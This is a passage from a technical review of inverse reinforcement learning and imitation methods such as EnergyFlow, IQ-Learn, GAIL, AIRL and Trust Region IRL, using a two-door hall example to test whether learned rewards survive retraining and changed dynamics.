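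Ji and colleagues tested energies as policies on RoboMimic, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. EnergyFlow averaged a 93.8% success rate over five tasks, compared with 91.2% for a standard diffusion policy with the same network backbone. On the hardest task, assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, EnergyFlow succeeded 84.2% of the time and the diffusion policy 77.2%. EnergyFlow also completed every attempt at two tasks on a real robot, after ten demonstrations of each.

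Implicit behavioural cloning averaged 22.4% in the same comparison and never succeeded on the two hardest tasks. In theory, it learns the same function as EnergyFlow. The difference in results probably comes from how the methods train the energy and search for its minimum, so a method can learn the right kind of function and still choose actions poorly.

### Log-probabilities as rewards

Requiring exp(−E(s, a)) to sum to 1 in each state fixes the offset. This makes −E the log-probability and −αE the soft advantage. As the previous section showed, an agent that uses the soft advantage as a reward and sums it over a trip reproduces the expert's behaviour in the original hall but fails after the door swap.

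Some recent methods for inferring rewards start from log π, because behavioural cloning supplies it directly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses it to represent the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that it is enough to compare the values of policies. In the hall, always taking b is worth 2 more than always taking c under the true reward. With log π as the reward, the two policies are worth −0.127 and −2.127, so the difference is still 2. Such comparisons are valid only in the environment the demonstrations came from.

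*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) turned the idea into a training method. It clones the expert, freezes the reward α(log π(a | s) − log p(a | s)), where p gives every action the same probability, and then improves the clone by reinforcement learning on that reward. The gains come from states that the recordings don't cover. If the clone were perfect in every state, the reinforcement learning would achieve little, since the clone is already the best policy for its own reward at the same temperature.

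Watson and colleagues designed their reward to be positive for the expert's actions in recorded states, negative for other actions in those states, and zero in all other states. An agent that has drifted away from the recorded states can then earn more by returning to them. For this to work, the cloned policy must spread its probability evenly over all actions in unfamiliar states. An ordinary network's predictions there typically collapse to the extremes of the action range, so Watson and colleagues changed the network's final layer to make it fall back to an even spread. The reward in unfamiliar states therefore comes from the network's design rather than from the expert's demonstrations.

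The positive rewards caused a problem in manipulation tasks, which end when the robot succeeds. The expert's average reward per step is α times a measure of how far its choices are from an even spread, which is never negative, so an agent can collect more reward by delaying success. Watson and colleagues subtracted an upper bound from the reward to make it negative at every step. Subtracting a constant from every step doesn't change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends, but in a task that ends it can determine whether the agent does better by delaying or by finishing quickly. The size of the bound follows from the form of the cloned policy, but the experimenters decided to subtract it, knowing that these tasks end in success.

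Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger experiment in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*. They started from pi-0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots, and trained a small policy by cloning to supply the reward. The robot carried out the average of the two policies' actions while the small policy kept learning. On a simulated threading task, success rose from 14% to 92%. The method reached at least 90% on five of six tasks and made little progress on the sixth, a long assembly task. On a real arm pushing a cube along a track, it came close to perfect success after about 28 minutes of practice. Giving pi-0.5 the same number of extra expert samples instead brought its success to only about 50%.

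These results show that a frozen log-probability can be a useful reward in the environment where the expert worked. A retraining test would give stronger evidence, because here the learner started from the clone, was penalised for moving away from it, and had a success signal that ended each attempt. Scherer and colleagues also warn that the method reinforces the demonstrators' faults, such as hesitation.

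Neither paper tests the reward under new dynamics. Watson and colleagues trained policies without wind in a small grid world with one goal and one forbidden state, then tested them with random "wind". Their policy scored 0.044, close to the expert's 0.052, while plain cloning scored 0.002. This tests how robust the policies are, not whether the reward transfers. They acknowledge that their reward is shaped by the environment of the demonstrations, and consider this a reasonable compromise because engineers can rarely collect demonstrations in two environments.

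### Adding up raw energies

Without the normalisation, summing energies gives the wrong returns even in the original hall. With a temperature of 1 and all offsets set to zero, −E equals Q. Door b scores 2 because of the reward in room B, and leaving room B scores another 2. So the path through b scores 4 and the path through c scores 0, although the true returns are 2 and 0. A maximum-entropy agent that uses these scores as rewards picks b with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98.2%, instead of the expert's 88.1%.

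The error grows on longer trips because the Q-value at each step includes all the rewards still to come. Summing Q-values therefore counts the first step's reward once, the second step's twice and the tenth step's ten times. Discounting doesn't change these multiples.

Optimising summed Q-values can reverse a preference as well as exaggerate it. Suppose that walking through door *c* now gives an immediate reward of 3. The path through *c* is worth 3 and the path through *b* is worth 2, so the expert picks *c* 73% of the time. The summed Q-values are 3 for *c* and 4 for *b*, because the later reward on the path through *b* counts twice, so an agent that optimises them picks *b* 73% of the time.

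The offsets can do even more damage. If training on the original rewards happens to leave the energy in room C lower by 5, the path through c scores 5 and the path through b still scores 4, so c becomes the best plan. The offset can't be detected from the recorded choices, because the room has only one exit. A planner using this energy would lead the agent to the empty room on every trip, even though the energy fits the expert's choices perfectly.

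### Centring the energy

Ji and colleagues recognise that the offset is a problem for reinforcement learning, so they *centre* the energy before using it as a reward. In each state, they draw 16 random actions, average their energies, and subtract the energy of the chosen action from that average. Any offset shifts both numbers equally, so it cancels out.

They then trained new agents for 200,000 steps on two of the RoboMimic tasks, in what amounts to a retraining test. Agents with the raw energy as their reward stopped improving early, while agents with the centred energy performed nearly as well as those trained on a detailed hand-written reward. Combining the centred energy with a signal for completing the task worked best. On one of the tasks, success fell from 95.3% to 78.4% when they raised the noise setting used to compute the energy from 0.001 to 0.1.

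Centring also works in the hall. Subtracting the average over both doors gives a score of 1 for b and −1 for c, and the single exits from the rooms score 0. The paths differ by the correct amount, 2, and the agent picks b 88.1% of the time.

Centring doesn't work in general, because the average over random actions is not the soft value. It can reward an agent for visiting places where a random action would be disastrous. Suppose room C has a second exit with a reward of −10. The expert almost never uses that exit, so the expert's choice of door hardly changes. But the average Q-value in room C is now about −5, so leaving by the harmless exit scores +5. The path through c then scores −1 + 5 = 4 and the path through b scores 1, so an agent with the centred reward picks c 95% of the time.

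Ji and colleagues concede that an offset for each state can change the best policy, unless the offset is potential-based shaping. They say centring works because it bases the reward on transitions between states, but the formula contains only the current state and action. Centring worked on the two tasks, but the theorem about energies doesn't guarantee that it will work on others.

### Recovering a reward from a Q-function

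Double counting has an exact remedy. Since Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], subtracting the value of what comes next leaves the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) builds an imitation method on this inversion. It trains a single Q-function and computes the policy (proportional to exp Q at a temperature of 1), the soft value and the reward from it. Training raises the recovered reward along the expert's trips and lowers the soft value of the starting states. The soft value is the most the learner could achieve under that reward, so training favours rewards under which the expert does well compared with the best alternative. Earlier methods alternated between improving a reward and improving a policy, which IQ-Learn replaces with a single optimisation.

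The subtraction requires the dynamics. In the hall, Q(A, b) = 2 and V(B) = 2, so the reward for door b is 0 and the reward of 2 belongs to room B. But Q(A, b) alone isn't enough to determine how much of the 2 is immediate reward. An analyst who wrongly believed that b led to room C and c to room B would calculate a reward of 2 for door b and −2 for door c. IQ-Learn therefore needs the next state, either from recorded transitions or from a model of the environment.

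The ambiguity between states remains after the inversion. Raising the Q-value in room C by 5 changes the recovered rewards to −5 for taking door c and 5 for leaving room C. These two rewards cancel in the original hall, so the reward still fits, but they don't cancel after the doors are swapped.

IQ-Learn settles the ambiguity by adding a penalty on the reward, such as its square, averaged over the expert's steps. The best reward for a step then depends only on how often the learner takes that step compared with the expert. Every trip through door b is also a trip out of room B, so the two steps get equal rewards. If the penalty is weak, the advantage of 2 splits into 1 for the door and 1 for the room. This is the mixture from the previous section's table, and it wrongly predicts an even choice after the swap.

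IQ-Learn performed well in the environment where the demonstrations were given. From one demonstration of a simulated humanoid walking, it scored 5,227 against the expert's 5,313, while the other methods in the comparison scored below 650. On a simpler hopping robot, the rewards it recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But Garg and colleagues list as a limitation that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't simply be reused in a different environment.

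The same inversion can turn a diffusion policy into a reward. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first fit a Q-function to the policy's slopes, while requiring recorded actions to score higher than nearby ones by a small margin. They then estimate the soft value from the Q-function, infer an offset for each state, and subtract the future value to get the reward. In most of their experiments, this was two to three times faster than the fastest existing methods, with rewards that were as good or better. The offset needs a separate step because the slopes don't determine it. But by the theorem of Cao and colleagues, choices made in one environment are compatible with any offset, so this step must rely on a further assumption.

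### Energies that compare states by how often the expert visits them

Liu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, fit a different quantity. The *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a) of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. In their method, EBIL, the energy is −log ρ(s, a) for the expert, plus one constant for the whole environment. Because ρ(s, a) is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action,

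−E(s, a) = log π(a | s) + log ρ(s) + constant.

These energies can be compared between states, but the comparison only reflects how often the demonstrator visits each one. A junction that the driver crosses every day gets a high score even if its only merit is that it lies on the way to work.

EBIL fits this energy by score matching, freezes it, and trains a new agent with −E as the reward and a bonus for randomness, aiming to match the expert's occupancy measure. Liu and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's and expert's occupancy measures is at most the average energy minus the policy's entropy, plus a constant. The agent minimises this upper bound. In a finite environment, the bound leaves out the randomness of the states the agent visits, so minimising it can give a policy that is too concentrated.

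In the hall, 88.1% of trips include door b, and the same 88.1% include leaving room B. Each of these two steps therefore scores 2 more than its counterpart on the other path, for a total difference of 4. The new agent picks b 98.2% of the time, as it does with raw Q-values. Liu and colleagues also mention a simpler method of converting the energies in each state directly into probabilities. This would give exactly 88.1%, but they expect it to be difficult with continuous or high-dimensional actions.

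On standard control benchmarks, EBIL did about as well as adversarial methods, which train a reward and a policy against each other. Ji and colleagues report a much lower average of 61.7% for EBIL on RoboMimic, but they describe training its energy against the learner's own behaviour, which the original method avoids. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well the original method performs.

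The table gives the choices of a maximum-entropy agent at temperature 1 that adds up each score over a whole trip. After the swap, door c leads to the room with the reward.

| Score used as a reward | Picks b, original doors | Picks b, doors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Log-probability | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Raw energy, no offsets | 98.2% | 50% |
| Raw energy, 5 lower in room C | 26.9% | 99.3% |
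| Centred energy | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| IQ-Learn reward, weak squared penalty | 88.1% | 50% |
| EBIL reward | 98.2% | 50% |

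## Discriminators: scores that compare the expert with the current learner

The energies in the previous section depend only on the demonstrations, but a discriminator's score also depends on the current learner. The score comes from a classifier trained to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. As the learner improves, the classifier has less difference to detect. The final score is therefore a poor guide to what the expert wanted, even if the policy trained on it imitates the expert perfectly.

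### How GAIL trains a policy

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, GAIL. IRL algorithms of the time solved a complete reinforcement-learning problem for each candidate reward, although researchers often judged the result only by how well the final policy imitated the expert. GAIL trains the policy directly, by repeating three steps:

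1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records the state-action pairs it visits.
2. A discriminator D(s, a) learns to estimate the probability that a pair came from the expert, given equal amounts of data from the expert and the learner.
3. The policy takes a small reinforcement-learning step towards pairs with higher scores, with a bonus for randomness.

Let ρE and ρπ be the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. For each state-action pair, the classifier's training maximises

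ρE log D + ρπ log(1 − D).

Setting the derivative, ρE/D − ρπ/(1 − D), to zero gives the best possible discriminator, which *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) writes as

D(s, a) = ρE(s, a) / (ρE(s, a) + ρπ(s, a)).

The odds D/(1 − D) then equal ρE/ρπ, and their logarithm is the *log ratio*, log(ρE/ρπ). It is positive for steps the expert takes more often than the learner and negative for steps the expert takes less often. (Some papers swap the two labels, which reverses the signs.)

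With this discriminator, the classifier's objective measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states that the learner then minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them minus a multiple of the policy's entropy. The divergence is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has recovered the expert's policy.

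In the two-door hall, the expert picks door b 88.1% of the time. Against a learner that picks each door half the time, the log ratio is ln(0.881/0.5) = +0.57 for b and ln(0.119/0.5) = −1.43 for c. The table shows how these scores change with the learner.

| Learner picks b | Log ratio for b | Log ratio for c |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.57 | −1.43 |
| 70% | +0.23 | −0.92 |
| 85% | +0.04 | −0.23 |
| 88.1% | 0 | 0 |
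| 95% | −0.08 | +0.87 |

Each score corrects one particular learner. It is higher for b when the learner picks b less often than the expert does, and higher for c when the learner picks b more often, even though the expert's preferences never change.

### Retraining on a frozen score

When the learner matches the expert, D is ½ for every pair and the log ratio is 0. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives this as the reason GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. In the hall, a new agent that optimises the frozen final score, with the usual bonus for randomness, picks each door half the time. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify GAIL as an IRL method because GAIL does not recover the reward function.

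Freezing an earlier score doesn't help either. The scores for the 50% learner count the preference for b twice, as EBIL's reward does, so the path through b scores 4 higher than the path through c. A maximum-entropy agent fully trained on these scores picks b 98.2% of the time. A discriminator trained against that agent scores the path through c 4 higher, so the next fully trained agent picks b only 1.8% of the time, and the swings get larger with every round.

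GAIL avoids these swings by updating the policy only slightly on each score. These corrections accumulate in the policy, so what GAIL learns about the expert ends up there and disappears from the score.

### Discriminators trained on limited data

In practice, discriminators do not settle neatly at ½. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) studied the discriminator of Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that classifies pairs of successive states. The task was to make a simulated humanoid walk like the people in motion-capture recordings.

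In one experiment, a policy was trained on 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and then frozen while the discriminator was retrained. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations, and its predictions for the policy's motions fell to zero. When each motion is described by many numbers, two finite sets of recordings rarely overlap, so a flexible classifier can separate them even if the policy walks well. The estimated log ratio then becomes very negative for everything the policy does, whereas the exact log ratio for a good policy would be close to zero.

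In another experiment, they froze the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and kept training the discriminator. The frozen policy's rewards still varied widely, though less when it was frozen later. The discriminator's output also declined on average with distance from the expert's data, but with a large spread at every distance.

Diwan and his co-authors attribute the noise to the discriminator's training data, which comes only from the expert and the learner. The discriminator's values for other behaviour are arbitrary. This matters less during normal training, because the discriminator soon trains on whatever the policy does next. But a policy trained from scratch behaves randomly at first, and the final discriminator may not have trained on such behaviour for a long time. A planner that searches for high-scoring behaviour can run into the same problem.

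NEAR replaces the discriminator with an energy fitted to noisy copies of the expert's state transitions. The energy network is frozen before reinforcement learning begins, and the program switches to less noisy versions of the energy as the policy improves. With dozens of recordings, NEAR and AMP imitated about equally well. On walking, both had an average pose error of 0.51 metres, and on running, NEAR's was 0.62 and AMP's 0.65. With a single recording, AMP did better, with an error of 0.41 metres against NEAR's 0.66 on a mummy-style walk and 0.58 against 0.78 on a spinning kick. Diwan and colleagues call it an open question why adversarial methods perform so well despite their faults.

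### Rewards for staying alive

GAIL programs often use −log(1 − D) or log D as the reward instead of the log ratio. Both increase with D, but the first is always positive and the second is always negative. If D is ½ everywhere, the agent gains 0.69 per step with the first and loses 0.69 per step with the second. The sign alone can give the agent a reason to prolong an episode (if positive) or end it (if negative), as in the manipulation tasks of Watson and colleagues.

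Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out when an agent gets more reward by prolonging the episode. Suppose an ideal discriminator gives a reward R for each expert action and 0 for any other, and that one more expert action would finish the task. If the agent finishes, it gets R. If it alternates between a wrong action and an expert action, it gets nothing now, R after one step, R again two steps later, and so on. With discount factor γ, this is worth γR/(1 − γ²), which is at least R once γ reaches 0.618. Most programs use a discount factor close to 1, so the agent gets more reward by never finishing.

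They tested several reward formulas in small grid worlds, with 1,000 expert episodes for training. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent completed the task, over three training runs.

| Reward | Reach goal in empty room | Fetch key, unlock door, reach goal | Open the red one of four doors | Open red door, then blue | Reach goal, avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
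| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| log D, with D fixed at ½ | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the end state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Log ratio | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With D fixed at ½, the reward contained no information from the demonstrations. The agent still always reached the goal in the empty room, because that was the only way to stop the penalties. In the four-door task, opening any door ended the episode, so the agent tended to open the nearest one. Success at a task is therefore poor evidence that a learned score represents the task.

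*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposed the remedy in the fourth row, which is to learn a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of assuming that reward is zero. Jena and co-authors' version of this did badly where an episode could end in either success or failure, perhaps because the agent could not tell the two endings apart.

The log ratio can be positive or negative, which removes most of the bias but not all of it. Its average over the learner's own steps is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's occupancy measure from the expert's, so it is negative until the learner matches the expert. In the hall, the average for the 50% learner is −0.43 per step.

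### Why classical IRL leaves a usable reward

Classical maximum-entropy IRL also compares the learner's frequencies with the expert's, but it *adds* a multiple of the difference to the current reward. When the frequencies match, the additions stop, but the accumulated reward remains.

Ho and Ermon explain this in terms of constrained optimisation. The learner looks for the most random policy that visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does. Each pair's constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating it, and the classical IRL reward consists of these multipliers. In the hall, the objective still favours more randomness when the learner matches the expert, and it takes a difference of 2 between the two paths' multipliers to hold the learner at 88.1%. GAIL's log ratio measures how far the learner violates the constraint, so it is zero when the learner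 matches the expert.

Sapora and colleagues conclude that there is good reason to expect retraining on the final reward to work for classical algorithms, because every round trains a policy to completion on the current reward. Most modern methods do only a small amount of policy optimisation per reward update. This requires much less interaction with the environment, but it removes that reason to expect retraining to work.

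A log ratio can still serve as a price if something multiplies it. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a learner that maximises its entropy minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its occupancy measure from the expert's. At the solution, or saddle point, the learner's policy π* is the best maximum-entropy policy for the reward

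r*(s, a) = β log(ρE(s, a)/ρπ*(s, a)).

For any finite β, the learner doesn't quite match the expert, because its objective also rewards randomness. As β grows, the log ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/β, so its product with β approaches a fixed value. The numbers for the hall are as follows.

| β | Learner picks b | Log ratio of b minus that of c | Reward of b minus that of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.1% | 0.667 | 0.67 |
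| 10 | 87.0% | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 88.0% | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| Limit | 88.1% | 0 | 1 |

Leaving room B also earns 1 more than leaving room C, which brings the total difference to 2. A new agent trained on the limiting reward picks b 88.1% of the time, so this reward passes the retraining test. If the expert picked the doors evenly, the limit would be zero, since a learner needs no reward to act randomly. But the limiting reward is also the mixture from the earlier tables, so it fails after the doors are swapped, as IQ-Learn's reward does.

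Multiplying the final score of a GAIL run by a large β would not recover this reward. At β = 100, the discriminator would have to detect a difference of 0.01, and an estimation error of that size would change the reward by 1.

### AIRL

Fu and his co-authors keep GAIL's cheap policy updates but build the learner's own policy into the classifier. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the discriminator has the form

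D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)).

The program already has π(a | s), the current policy's probability for the action, so it only has to learn f. The log odds are f − log π, so the policy receives f as its reward plus a bonus for randomness. When the learner matches the expert, D = ½ requires f = log π, which isn't zero. In the hall, f is then −0.127 for door b and −2.127 for door c. Because every trip passes through the hall, the best f for the two doors has these values even against the 50% learner.

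This f is the log-probability reward, which still sends the agent through door b after the swap. Fu and colleagues call it "heavily entangled" with the training environment and found that it encouraged mere mimicry after the environment changed. They therefore split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The term h provides potential-based shaping, and g is the reward the experimenter keeps. In the hall, f is 2 higher for door b than for door c. Since g(A) and h(A) are the same for both doors, h must be 2 higher in room B than in room C. Leaving either room is certain, so f is 0 there, and g must therefore also be 2 higher in room B. After the swap, an agent retrained on g goes to room B through door c 88.1% of the time, as the expert does.

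Fu and colleagues prove that if g depends only on the state, and the dynamics are deterministic and link the states suitably, then g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant. The result depends on the restriction on g. If g could also depend on the action, it could equal log π, with h zero everywhere, and the classifier would fit just as well.

The transfer tasks used to test AIRL included a maze whose layout was flipped after training and a four-legged robot whose front legs were shortened and disabled. AIRL did about as well as GAIL on tasks without transfer and much better on tasks with it. But the theorem applies to a fully trained discriminator, and a run with small policy steps and limited data may end with a discriminator that is far from fully trained.

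### Retraining tests on standard methods

Sapora and colleagues ran the retraining test on rewards from a GAIL-style method. They gave the method 100 expert trajectories for each of several simulated robots and added common improvements, such as a gradient penalty to stabilise the discriminator. On the ant, new agents trained on the final reward ended with a negative return under the true reward. On the hopping, walking and humanoid robots, they stopped improving well below the expert's level.

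Their method, EvIL, repairs this in two stages. The first, called IRL++, makes three main changes to training:

- The discriminator trains on trajectories from all earlier policies as well as the latest one.
- Five discriminators train against five separate learners, and their average is the reward.
- The program occasionally resets a learner to a random policy, less often as training goes on.

The hall example shows why old data helps. Suppose half the learner data comes from a 50% policy and half from a policy that matches the expert. The average frequency of b is then 69%, and the log ratio is still 1.2 higher for b than for c at the door, and again in the rooms. A new agent trained on this score picks b 91.7% of the time. This is much better than 50%, but the exact figure depends on which old policies are in the data. Resets have a similar effect, because they keep giving the discriminator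 examples of how a new agent behaves at first.

Sapora and colleagues also measured the correlation between the recovered and true rewards. With five learners, it was 0.14 for the standard method and 0.67 for EvIL. Adding only resets to the standard method raised it to 0.63, and adding only old trajectories raised it to 0.43. A larger reward network lowered it to −0.02, so a lack of capacity probably didn't cause the standard method's low correlation. Correlation is an imperfect measure because shaping can change it without changing the best policy. However, new agents trained on the IRL++ reward also did significantly better when they had enough time.

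The second stage speeds up retraining by using an evolution strategy to search for a shaping potential. In each generation, the program creates 64 random variants of the current potential, trains an agent on each, and moves the potential towards the variants whose agents learned fastest. After 300 generations, new agents matched or exceeded the expert on the hopping and humanoid robots. Shaping cannot change which policy is best, so this stage only helps the optimiser find it. The search requires 19,200 partial training runs, which is practical in a simulator but would take more training than it saves on a real robot.

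EvIL also did better than behavioural cloning and the unshaped IRL++ reward in altered environments. One test replaced 5% of the agent's actions at random, and another varied the lengths of the robot's limbs. These changes disturb the robot's movements without reversing the effect of an action, so they are milder than a door swap.

### Smaller reward updates

Two recent methods try to keep the policy close to optimal for the reward throughout training, without solving a full reinforcement-learning problem each time. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limit how much the reward can change in one update. They prove that if the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward before each update, a small enough change never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations. The step size in the proof is too small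 to be useful, so their practical algorithm, PIRO, applies an adjustable penalty to changes in the reward and trains the policy for several rounds between updates.

With a single expert trajectory, PIRO scored 5,967 on the ant task, compared with 5,926 for the expert and 997 for GAIL. On a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, it scored only 254 even with ten trajectories, compared with the expert's 1,063. These scores come from policies trained alongside the reward, so they do not show whether training a new policy on the learned reward would work. To test transfer, Chen and colleagues used a reward learned without wind to train a simulated moon lander in wind. Their evidence is a set of example landings, most of them successful.

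Trust Region IRL instead limits how far the *policy* may move, and then corrects the reward to suit the policy. Suppose the policy πᵢ is optimal for the current reward rᵢ. Each round has three steps:

1. A discriminator estimates the log ratio, and the program moves the reward a fraction ε of the way towards β times that ratio. Call the result r̃.
2. The policy improves on r̃ but pays a penalty of η times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from πᵢ, which keeps it nearby.
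3. The program goes back to rᵢ and repeats the reward update with the smaller fraction ε/(1 + η).

The new policy is exactly optimal for the corrected reward, although the penalty kept it from being optimal for r̃. The penalty has the same effect as adding η log πᵢ to r̃ and dividing the sum by 1 + η. Because πᵢ is optimal for rᵢ, log πᵢ equals rᵢ plus a shaping term, which does not affect the best policy in this environment. Dropping that term gives (r̃ + ηrᵢ)/(1 + η), the corrected reward from step 3.

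In the hall, suppose the reward starts at zero and the learner at 50%, with β = 1, ε = ½ and η = 1. The provisional reward r̃ makes the path through b worth 2 more than the path through c, so full training would bring the learner to 88.1%, but the penalty stops it at 73.1%. The correction reduces the difference to 1, and 73.1% is the best maximum-entropy choice for that corrected reward.

In practice, the program replaces the exact log ratio with a discriminator's estimate, and the guarantee holds only approximately. Each reward is a weighted sum of all past discriminators, so the program keeps roughly the last hundred and compresses the older ones into a single network.

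On eight simulated robot tasks, the method's aggregate score was 0.79 of the expert's, compared with 0.33 for GAIL and 0.17 for AIRL. The gain doesn't seem to come only from limiting policy updates, since GAIL with the same limit performed poorly, as did the method without its reward correction.

Diwan and colleagues then ran the retraining and transfer tests. Scores in the table are scaled so that, in each environment, a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

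| Task | Trust Region IRL: original policy | Retrained | Changed dynamics | AIRL: original policy | Retrained | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, later flipped | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant, later with disabled legs | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half-cheetah, later in a headwind | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Half-cheetah, later in Mars gravity | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
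| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.68 | 0.12 | – |

The hopper row shows most clearly why retraining tests matter. AIRL produced the better policy during training, but its frozen reward was much less useful to a new agent. NEAR's reward is fixed from the start, so training and retraining gave the same result, but the reward was still poor, with scores of only 0.09 to 0.46.

According to the paper, its reward can be "globally optimized". The maze result supports this, but on the other robots the retrained policies performed between a sixth and a third worse than the original policy. A perfect optimiser might reduce that loss.

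The transfer results also depend on an assumption about which quantities matter to the reward. For these tests, Diwan and colleagues used a version whose reward is a weighted sum of features learned from quantities they considered relevant. They report that such restrictions can greatly improve the recovered rewards, and acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, cannot otherwise identify which of several rewards the expert was pursuing. The reward correction explains why retraining works better, but the choice of features may explain much of the success after the dynamics changed.

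## Costs trained through a planner: scores fitted to one optimiser

Some systems are trained with a planner inside the model. The planner searches for the best plan under the current cost (a reward with its sign reversed), and the program compares that plan with what the expert did and adjusts the cost to reduce the difference. The trained system may act just like the expert even when the cost is wrong, because the cost is fitted only through that planner's output, and a mistake in the planner can produce a compensating mistake in the cost.

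### The nested problem

In a typical system, the planner starts in state s₁ and chooses actions a₁, …, a_H for the next H steps, where H is the *horizon*. It predicts each next state with a world model f, so that sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and looks for the cheapest plan:

plan(s₁, θ) = the a₁, …, a_H that minimise C_θ(s₁, a₁) + … + C_θ(s_H, a_H).

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the cost. Training wraps a second minimisation around the first:

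choose θ to minimise the average of ‖plan(s₁, θ) − the expert's actions‖².

The outer problem only requires that this planner, with this world model, horizon and number of optimisation steps, does what the expert did, whether or not the expert was minimising C_θ.

Maximum-entropy IRL also fits its reward around an inner optimisation problem. Its output counts as a candidate reward because we assume the expert was solving that same problem. For a cost trained through a planner to count as one, we must likewise assume the expert was solving the planner's problem.

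To adjust θ, the program must know how the plan responds to a small change in the cost. One method is to run the planner for a fixed number of steps and differentiate through each of them. Another uses the fact that the slope of the total cost J with respect to the plan is zero at a minimum. The slope must stay zero as θ changes, which gives

d plan/dθ = −(∂²J/∂a²)⁻¹ ∂²J/∂a∂θ.

This formula holds however the planner found the minimum, as long as it found one. Amos, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) apply the idea to model predictive control in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*. They warn that the gradients are usually wrong if the planner stops before its plan has settled, as it often does when the world model is a neural network.

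### Terrain costs for mobile robots

The earliest of these methods doesn't need to differentiate the planner. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, started from a practical problem with outdoor robots. Perception software produced maps of features such as slope and vegetation, the planner needed a cost for every cell of the map, and engineers tuned the conversion by hand. Their program instead learns a weight for each feature from example routes, by repeating three steps:

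1. The planner finds the best route under the current costs, with a bonus for each cell that is not on the expert's route.
2. The program compares the features along this route with those along the expert's.
3. It raises the cost of features that the planner's route has more of, and lowers the cost of features that the expert's route has more of.

The bonus makes the expert's route win by a margin, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from it. Let R be the total reward of a route and L its total bonus. For each example, the program minimises

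the largest value of R(route) + L(route) over all routes, minus R(expert's route),

together with a penalty on large weights. The problem is convex, so there are no poor local minima to get stuck in, and any fast planner can do the first step. Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a standard search for cheapest paths.

In the two-door hall, suppose the expert always takes door b, the features are the two rooms, and the bonus for the wrong room is 1. The smallest weights that satisfy the margin make room B worth 1 more than room C. Doubling the bonus would double this difference. So the demonstrations determine which room is better, but the engineer sets the size of the difference by choosing the bonus.

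In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues gave the program different example routes through the same region of a map, one keeping to the road and the other more "clandestine". The planner's behaviour in a separate region differed correspondingly. They showed these results as pictures rather than success rates, but the set-up was favourable for recovering a reward because the planner searched all the way to the goal on a map with the right connections. The learned cost is then an IRL reward in Ng and Russell's original sense, with the usual ambiguity. The planner still limits the form of that cost, because A* needs every cost to be positive. A scenic road can therefore have a low cost, but driving round in a loop can never reduce the total.

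### A planner with the wrong map

Now suppose the planner's map of the hall swaps the doors, so that b leads to room C and c leads to room B. Rewards attach only to leaving the rooms, and the planner follows the maximum-entropy model at temperature 1. The expert still picks b 88.1% of the time. To match this, the planner's value for room C must be 2 higher than its value for room B. Training therefore assigns a reward of 2 to leaving C and 0 to leaving B, the reverse of the true reward.

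The agent imitates the expert perfectly and collects the same 1.76 per trip, because the real door b leads to room B whatever the map shows. If an engineer then corrects the map, the planner improves but the behaviour gets worse. The agent picks c 88.1% of the time, mostly ends up in the empty room, and collects 0.24.

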